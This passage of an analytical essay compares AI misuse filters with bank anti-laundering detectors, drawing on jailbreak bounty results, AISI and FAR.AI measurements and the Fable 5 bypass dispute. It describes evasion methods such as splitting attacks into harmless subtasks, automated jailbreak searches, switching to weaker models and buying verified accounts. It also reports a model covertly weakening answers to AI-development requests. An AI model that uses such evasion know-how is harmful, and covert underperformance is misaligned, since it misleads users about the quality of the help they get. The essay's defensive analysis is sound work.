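The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, which is weak evidence. If the system had been as weak as the first generation, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by luck. If it had been only as strong as the third system in the table, they would have found one or none nearly half the time. So the final system is probably more robust than the first generation, but the test provides almost no evidence that it is more robust than the version just before it. Its clear advantage over that version is its lower cost.

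Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions. Testers then had less reason to report an attack that answered only six questions, which could have lowered the count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic also gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped them succeed. It is hard to say which change had the larger effect.

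A footnote about the third system shows that test results depend heavily on who does the testing. People in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result for the final system.

### The AI Security Institute's measurements

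The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own experts to test filters from several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

That is a roughly 40-fold increase, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and used an already public weakness in the first model, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes for the first model therefore exclude the time spent discovering its weakness, and it might have taken much longer to jailbreak if nobody had published that weakness. AISI also doesn't name the models, so we can't tell from these times how much any one company improved.

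The gaps between models and between subjects were about as wide. AISI found that some recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025) said that getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, which may also be easier to filter because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions.

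Davies also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the separate classifiers, and the developer can't fix a weakness once the model has been downloaded.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, a model's score on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

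The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. This fits Vassilev's claim that no finite set of guardrails can stop everything, but the result comes from attacks by skilled people and doesn't depend on his proof. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers using only their block-or-allow responses.

AISI's results from summer 2026 concern cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, AISI tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the reported problems after each one. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block those jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

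These testers had far more feedback than a criminal would, because they could read the policy the filter enforced, its reasoning about each case and the label it gave. The "within hours" result therefore doesn't show how long an outsider would need. It is better evidence of how well repairs work, since each round of fixes left other weaknesses that the same experts could find quickly.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, and tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability, as it solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the filters on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, then on none after OpenAI strengthened the filters. AISI's experts still found other jailbreaks, which suggests that even a very large automated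 search covers only some of the possible attacks.

OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. These figures cover refusals by the model itself, before any separate classifier is applied. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says it also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Such retests can confirm that old weaknesses remain closed, but they can't measure how long it would take to find a new one.

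### Measuring in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures robustness by the cost of an attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a program that tries many combinations of known jailbreak techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

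| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |

Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on the definition. By FAR.AI's standard, an attack that answered seven of Anthropic's eight questions would be universal, but six would fall just short.

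GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in this test, although AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. The results are compatible because FAR.AI's program recombined known techniques without expert guidance, while AISI's experts could see inside the filter and invent new attacks. OpenAI had also repaired the weaknesses that AISI reported before launch. FAR.AI warns that its prices apply to a low-effort attacker, and that for some models an expert's involvement increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate for one particular way of breaking the model, and an attacker with better ideas could pay less.

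The price of breaking each model makes the least protected ones easy to spot. Someone whose request fails on GPT-5.6 Sol can switch to a model that costs $58 to break, if it is capable enough for what they want. This displacement takes no skill, and a red-team test of a single model can't detect it.

### What hours of expert effort can say about attackers

A total such as 1,736 hours overstates the time an attacker would need, because it adds up the work of everyone who took part, including people who had little chance of success. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system reported needing 30 hours. In the test of the rebuilt first-generation system, the four attacks that answered all eight questions took 27 hours each on average.

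Those times come only from people who succeeded, so they don't describe a typical attacker either. A company mainly needs to know how soon the first of many attackers will get through. Suppose 100 people each spend 30 hours on a filter, and each has a 2% chance of breaking it in that time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that person publishes the method, the other 99 can use it in minutes, as AISI's expert did with the first of its two models. Until the company notices and repairs the weakness, the filter will mostly stop only attackers who can't find the method online.

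Attackers who work alone and keep getting blocked can lose their accounts, a problem most testers don't face. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so a 30-hour search at that pace would involve about 3,400 attempts. If the filter blocked half of them and the company closed an account after 50 blocks, the attacker would use up 34 accounts. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban accounts that reach certain risk levels, but how much this slows attackers depends on how easily they can get new accounts and whether the company can link those to the old ones. Neither the bounty tests nor AISI's times measured this delay.

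A pace of 114 attempts an hour is one every 32 seconds, so some of Anthropic's testers were probably running scripts. As attackers automate more of the search, hours of human effort become a poorer measure of its difficulty. An expert might spend an afternoon setting up a program that then runs for weeks, so counting the expert's hours would miss most of the work. FAR.AI's cheapest successful search cost less than a restaurant meal for two, but at $1.50 per hour of computing, OpenAI's automated search would have cost about $1 million. Few criminals would spend $1 million on a search, though a government might.

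The speed at which experts break a filter probably overstates the danger from beginners. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its tests also measured only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could follow them. Anthropic's testers had a grader that could recognize a good answer and showed them when they had succeeded. A novice has no such help, and if disguising a request to get past the filter halves the model's accuracy, the novice may not be able to tell a working procedure from a wrong one.

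## AI misuse filters after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Before the release, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the filter, and a day later the government forced the model offline.

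### Release, withdrawal and return

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive work, but released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. If those classifiers failed badly, anyone with an account could use Mythos 5's hacking ability.

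Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

Accounts of June 12 differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. Early that evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States,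 from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in over 99% of cases, this classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

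The 99% figure describes one known technique. At a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker. It gives no figure for variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next. The 18 days between the order and its removal are a poor guide to how fast a company can repair a filter, because Anthropic was negotiating with the government for much of that time.

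### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first. The researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that could test whether a repair had worked, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic's account differs slightly, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

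Anthropic considered this bypass minor because other models could do the same work. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. In its view, the researchers had got past the filter but had not accessed the capabilities that made Mythos dangerous.

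The administration disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

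Most of the outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. They had asked the model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, which she considered the most valuable thing a model can do for security. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down.

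These experts were not all neutral. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and many of the people who signed the letter use such models in their work. But Anthropic has the stronger case about what the researchers obtained, because it named the models it tested and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat its comparison, whereas the government published no technical evidence.

What else the bypass could have unlocked is less clear. Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws, which Anthropic described as relatively simple. A weaker model's success on easy problems does not show that Fable 5 would have refused harder ones under the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but its public account describes only tests on the vulnerabilities in the report.

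The order is also weak evidence of how dangerous the bypass was, because officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass.

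Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

The dispute affects how to measure a filter's durability. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter lasted two days if any bypass counts as a failure, but if only a universal jailbreak counts, it was still working when Anthropic wrote about it on June 30. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes jailbreak-proof models as one option for ending the standoff, and notes that perfect resistance may be impossible. A government that withdrew every model with a narrow bypass would probably have to withdraw all models.

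### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that a bypass can be harmless depends on where the company sets its classifiers' decision boundary. It sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this band the safety margin. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer than they are should get only requests in this margin past the classifiers.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests score at least 70 if nobody disguises them. A jailbreak that lowers every score by d points gets a request past the threshold t if its original score is below t + d. Nothing dangerous gets through as long as

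t + d ≤ 70

so the margin, 70 − t, has to be at least as large as d. The table shows what happens with a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points. The last column gives invented numbers of harmless requests that score between the threshold and 70.

| Threshold | Margin | Original scores that the jailbreak gets through | Dangerous requests exposed | Harmless requests blocked per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
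| 70 | 0 | below 90 | scores of 70 to 89 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | below 80 | scores of 70 to 79 | 300 |
| 50 | 20 | below 70 | none | 1,000 |
| 40 | 30 | below 60 | none | 2,300 |

With the threshold at 50, the jailbreak still works on requests that score between 50 and 69. A tester could truthfully report that the filter had failed even though nothing dangerous had come out, which is how Anthropic describes the Amazon case. A bank uses the same reasoning when it lowers its threshold to allow for customers who cut their deposits.

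The margin protects only against disguises that lower scores slightly. A universal jailbreak might lower them by 60 points, and no useful filter could have a margin that wide. The example also assumes that the classifier ranks requests correctly by danger. Ranking them is difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, in four categories.

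| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | making ransomware | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | developing exploits, or breaking into a system to test it | block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
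| Benign | debugging, or fixing a known flaw | allow, with some false positives |

The list makes the Amazon case look less clear-cut. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is low-risk, which fits Anthropic's account. But exploit development is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers showed how to exploit a vulnerability. A defender might run such code to check that a repair works, as Moussouris argued, and an attacker might run it on an unrepaired system. The classifier has to distinguish between them using only the conversation.

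A wider margin also produces more bypasses, because it blocks more legitimate requests. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked will often reword it and try again. In the company's logs, this behavior looks much like the start of a search for a jailbreak.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model and expected complaints. Security workers joked on launch day that the model would not do basic defensive tasks. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The classifier that ended the export controls then made the filter stricter for programmers.

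### The cost to biology users

The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A student revising for an exam or a patient trying to understand a blood test got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone developing a weapon. It says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

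On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its researchers had rewritten the classifier's constitution, or list of rules, to describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

The broad filter had been in place for about 40 days before the change, not counting the period when Fable 5 was offline. The change gave doctors and students most of what they wanted, but researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

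We can't tell from the 85% figure how much protection Anthropic gave up, because a company can reduce false positives either by training a classifier to better distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones or by moving the boundary closer to the dangerous ones. Anthropic seems to have done both. It says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but does not publish the share caught before and after the change. If the boundary is now closer to dangerous requests, a jailbreak that would have gotten answers only to homework questions in June might get answers to more harmful questions in August.

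Anthropic is trying to check who its professional users are as well as what they ask. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. This reduces the need for a wide safety margin for those users, because Anthropic no longer has to distinguish a virologist from a terrorist by their words alone. However, the looser safeguards also give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

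### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a filter that acted without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that when Fable 5 detected a request about developing advanced AI models, it would limit its own effectiveness. Someone who asked for help with software for training models could therefore mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

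Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about the effect on academic research. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the model's API would receive a reason for each refusal.

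The restriction itself stayed in place. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones, and the company also said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic wrote that making them robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, so the company could release the model sooner with very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

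This fits the theory that less feedback makes a boundary harder to find. When refusals are visible, people can adjust their requests in response, so the company needs a wide margin around the requests it wants to stop. It can use a narrower margin if every request gets a plausible answer. Anthropic has not published how much its false positives rose after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

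A weakened answer still gives the user some feedback. An AI developer can check its quality by running the code the model wrote, or by putting the same question to another model and comparing the answers. The people the safeguard was meant to stop could therefore detect it most easily. A less experienced student would have had more trouble noticing.

Hiding a safeguard also makes each false positive more harmful. A user who sees a refusal can go to another model, but one who unknowingly receives a bad answer may build on it and may lose days looking for the deliberate mistake. A false-positive rate doesn't reflect this added harm because it counts either case as one error.

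### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious Amazon's bypass was. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for purely informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

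The score adds up answers to four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: on how many kinds of task does the same technique work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

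Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale would have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5 but not settled it. Anthropic held that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, which implies a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0. The administration held that the bypass opened up abilities that no other public model had. That leaves one question, whether other public models had the same abilities, which the two sides could have tested before the order instead of after it.

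Measuring an attacker's gain against what other available models can do also means that one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of another company's breach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that some leading models are easy to break. If a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can already do a task, getting Fable 5 to do it adds little to what attackers can do. This is a sensible way to rank repairs, because attackers would use the easier model anyway. But if every company used it to decide whether to make repairs at all, each could cite the others as a reason to leave the same weakness unrepaired.

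In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

A scale is useful only if people report jailbreaks. Anthropic now has a public channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises it for letting people submit findings without a confidentiality agreement and publish them after agreeing on timing. But the channel does not pay, unlike Anthropic's earlier bounty programmes, and it does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

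### Misuse that companies have caught

The people who found the Fable 5 bypass wanted to report it, but AI companies also publish cases of customers who wanted to avoid detection.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group had split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, much as people who structure cash deposits split a large sum into smaller ones. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

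A safety margin does little to stop an attack split into separate tasks. If each task scores 30 by itself, a threshold of 40 lets them all through, and lowering it to 25 would block a lot of ordinary programming. The company has to look at many requests together, which usually means finding the attack after it has begun. This is one reason Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. An attacker who spread the work over several months could still outlast that period.

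Looking at requests together is harder if they come from different accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that they could use to train their own models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. In one case, a single network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

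The accused companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities, not get help with a weapon, but the number of accounts matters for any filter that relies on bans. The 30-hour search for a jailbreak described earlier used up 34 accounts, so a group with 24,000 could run about 700 such searches. Account bans may stop an individual, but they do little to hinder an organisation on this scale.

In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user who apparently went elsewhere after ChatGPT refused a request. The user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later came back for help editing a progress report on it.

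Such cases are good evidence that people misuse AI in these ways, but we can't reliably infer from them how often this happens. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. There were about 50 networks on its service if it caught 80% of them, and about 400 if it caught 10%. The published count could also rise either because misuse grew or because OpenAI got better at finding it.

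The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they are more likely to publish an unusual operation by a foreign government than a routine fraud. They can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. They also usually can't tell what happened after a conversation ended, so they may know that a model helped write malicious software but not whether anyone used the software.

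In June 2026, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, separately from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. But requests that had looked harmless to the classifiers might have looked harmless in that review too.

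## Where the comparison between banks and AI systems holds and fails

Launderers learn to evade banks' detectors, so by analogy, people who misuse AI should learn to evade its detectors in much the same way. The strength of this analogy depends on how similar banks and AI systems are in the features that affect how easily people can learn to evade a detector. The table compares seven of these features, and the last column shows whether banks or AI systems are easier to defend.

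| Feature | Banks | AI companies | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | slow, often silence | usually a clear refusal within seconds | banks |
| Cost of a probe | puts the deposit and the account at risk | almost nothing, until the company bans the account | banks |
| Identity checks | for every customer | for some uses only | banks |
| Punishment for probing | prison is possible | usually a ban at most | banks |
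| How findings spread | mostly through private contacts | often in public, but many fail on other models | unclear |
| Substitutes | other banks, cash, crypto services | other models, if they are capable enough | AI companies, for the newest abilities |
| Undoing harm | sometimes possible to trace and freeze money | no way to recall an answer | banks |

Banks have the advantage in five of the seven rows, so their experience is probably an optimistic guide for AI companies. But people who misuse AI may not behave like launderers. Few launderers in court records tried to find a hidden threshold, because bribing an employee or moving to a more permissive bank was easier. People have much less reason to avoid probing when it takes almost no effort, and red-team tests are better evidence than any bank's records of what happens in that situation.

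Probing a bank also tends to carry heavier penalties than probing an AI system. A launderer who deposits criminal money commits a crime even if the deposit is only a test. Someone who rewords a refused question usually risks only losing their account. AI companies can't punish probing severely, because honest users often reword refused requests too.

People who attack AI models share their findings more openly than launderers do, but a prompt that works on one model may not work on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve models. Only 4.7% worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% worked at most one time in ten on every model. Prompts that worked reliably on one model were more likely to work on another built from the same base model. Similarly, a launderer who learns one bank's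 secret threshold may not be able to rely on it at another bank, whereas the $10,000 reporting threshold is the same throughout the United States.

AI companies also see public jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch them. The underlying technique can still work once someone adapts it, but that takes more skill than copying, so publication helps experts for longer than it helps beginners.

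Timm and colleagues warned that people blocked by one model could "shop around" for another, as launderers already do with financial services. *Law enforcement, banks warn of money laundering gaps* (Medina, 2026) reports that in June 2026, four groups representing US police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors objected to a bill that they said would exempt some decentralised crypto services from controls. Coinbase, a large exchange, denied that the bill had such a loophole. But a launderer needs only a service that will take the money, while someone who wants help with a difficult attack needs a model capable of providing it. If only one or two companies have such a model, people they block have no alternative until other developers catch up.

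The last row matters most. A bank that fails to catch an illicit payment may get another chance, because the money still has to be held somewhere. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) recommends that authorities temporarily suspend suspicious transactions and freeze assets before criminals can move them. After the October 2026 theft from Binance, the companies that issued the stolen tokens froze about 45% of the money. But freezing is only a first step. In the UK, authorities permanently recovered just 28% of frozen criminal assets over seven years, according to an analysis by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, described in VinciWorks' *Asset recovery is UK’s real AML test in 2026*.

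Unlike a bank, which can freeze an account, an AI company can't take back an answer that someone has already copied. But the answer does no harm until the person acts on it. Building a weapon can take months, during which a supplier or the police may notice, while using a working exploit can take minutes. The same gap in a filter can therefore be far more dangerous for one kind of misuse than for another.

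### How much of the time a filter is open

Suppose attackers take F days on average to find a way past a filter, and the company then takes P days to notice the bypass and fix it. Then the search begins again. Over many rounds, the share of time that the filter is open is

P / (F + P)

The table gives this share for a slow and a fast repair.

| Days to find a bypass (F) | Open if a fix takes 14 days | Open if a fix takes 1 day |
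|---|---|---|
| 7 | 67% | 13% |
| 30 | 32% | 3% |
| 100 | 12% | 1% |

Durability depends only on the ratio of F, the time it takes to find a bypass, to P, the time it takes to repair it. Cutting the repair time from 14 days to one therefore helps as much as making the bypass take 14 times as long to find. Red-team tests measure F, so a company that reports only its testers' hours omits the repair time, which is also needed to judge durability.

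AI companies can also repair gaps much faster than banks can. An AI company can generate new training examples as soon as it knows about a jailbreak, whereas TD Bank left several of its cash monitoring scenarios switched off for about 11 years. Even if launderers had needed 630 days to find that gap, as in the slow threshold search, the bank would have been exposed 86% of the time.

The formula uses a single F, but F depends on how many people are searching. If one person needs 100 days on average, and is equally likely to succeed on any day, ten people working separately will find the first bypass in about ten days on average. With a 14-day repair, the filter is then open 58% of the time instead of 12%. An attacker may also keep a bypass secret, which delays the repair. If the company takes 60 days to notice the bypass and 14 more to fix it, P is 74 and a filter with an F of 100 is open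 43% of the time, although only to the people who know the bypass.

The formula also assumes that after each repair, the next bypass is as hard to find as the last. AISI's testers kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours of each round of fixes, so F may stay low no matter how often the company repairs the filter. The formula also counts every bypass as a complete failure, even one that only gets through harmless requests blocked as a safety margin.

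The comparison's largest omission is how long an attacker needs to keep getting past the filter. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around this question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The one in this paper concerns a novice who wants to cause large-scale harm, has less than $30,000 and needs many answers over weeks or months. The paper's hypothetical company checks identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its filters every 24 hours.

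In the model, safeguards work by costing the novice time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered so far, Q is how many the novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting around the safeguards. p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. This takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past them adds 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 50. The safeguards then stop the people who would have kept going for 20 days but not for 50.

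Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to rise above the company's limit, so a company that could respond within one month would be in time. The researchers describe the model as a toy with very uncertain inputs, but they are right to compare the company's response time with the time an attacker needs.

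Combining the two models shows why both F and P still matter for slow attacks. Suppose a project needs 90 days of answers, and the attacker learns of every bypass at once and resumes work each time the filter opens. The project takes about 135 days if the filter is open 67% of the time, but about two years if it is open 12% of the time, which is long enough that many people would give up.

An attacker who can cause harm with a single answer just has to wait for the next gap in the filters. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a company probably couldn't update its filters fast enough to stop such harm, and they leave this as an open problem. Banks, by contrast, can sometimes freeze a payment even when it goes through in seconds.

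### Checking who the customer is

A detector is only one part of a bank's defences. The bank also has to establish who a customer is before they can make a transaction. This makes each probe of the detector riskier for a launderer, because the bank can connect it to earlier ones and give the police a name.

The checks are far from reliable. TD accepted photocopied passports, and AudiA6's launderers ran thousands of exchange accounts under other people's identities. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes a test purchase in which the buyer received a live, verified account. Its documents were fake, and the company named on them was not in the relevant business registry. The purchase shows that some sellers deliver what they advertise, but not how common such accounts are.

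AI companies have begun to copy these checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for identification in "a few use cases". The user has to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Anthropic began these checks in April 2026, and Claude was the first major consumer AI service to check identities so thoroughly.

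Qian's article is mainly about how people get around such checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but developers there buy access from resellers through "transfer stations", servers abroad that pass on their requests. Anthropic sees the reseller's account instead of the real user. Separate suppliers provide the accounts, phone numbers and identities, so when Anthropic bans some accounts, the reseller can replace them within hours. Some suppliers reportedly pay people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person.

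Most transfer station customers are ordinary programmers, students and researchers. But a criminal could use the same service, and a ban would then fall on the wrong person, defeating the main purpose of an identity check. For Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, Qian found that sellers offered scans for under $30. If verified AI accounts cost the same, the 34 accounts in the earlier example of a jailbreak search would cost about $1,000.

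Transfer stations typically charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic. If identity checks had made accounts scarce, these resellers would probably charge more than the official price. This is only weak evidence that the checks fail, because Anthropic checks only some users, and resellers also save money by sharing subscriptions and by using free credits or stolen cards. Some may also sell their customers' conversations. Customers may not get the model they pay for. When researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center tested 17 such services, one model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real one scored about 84%.

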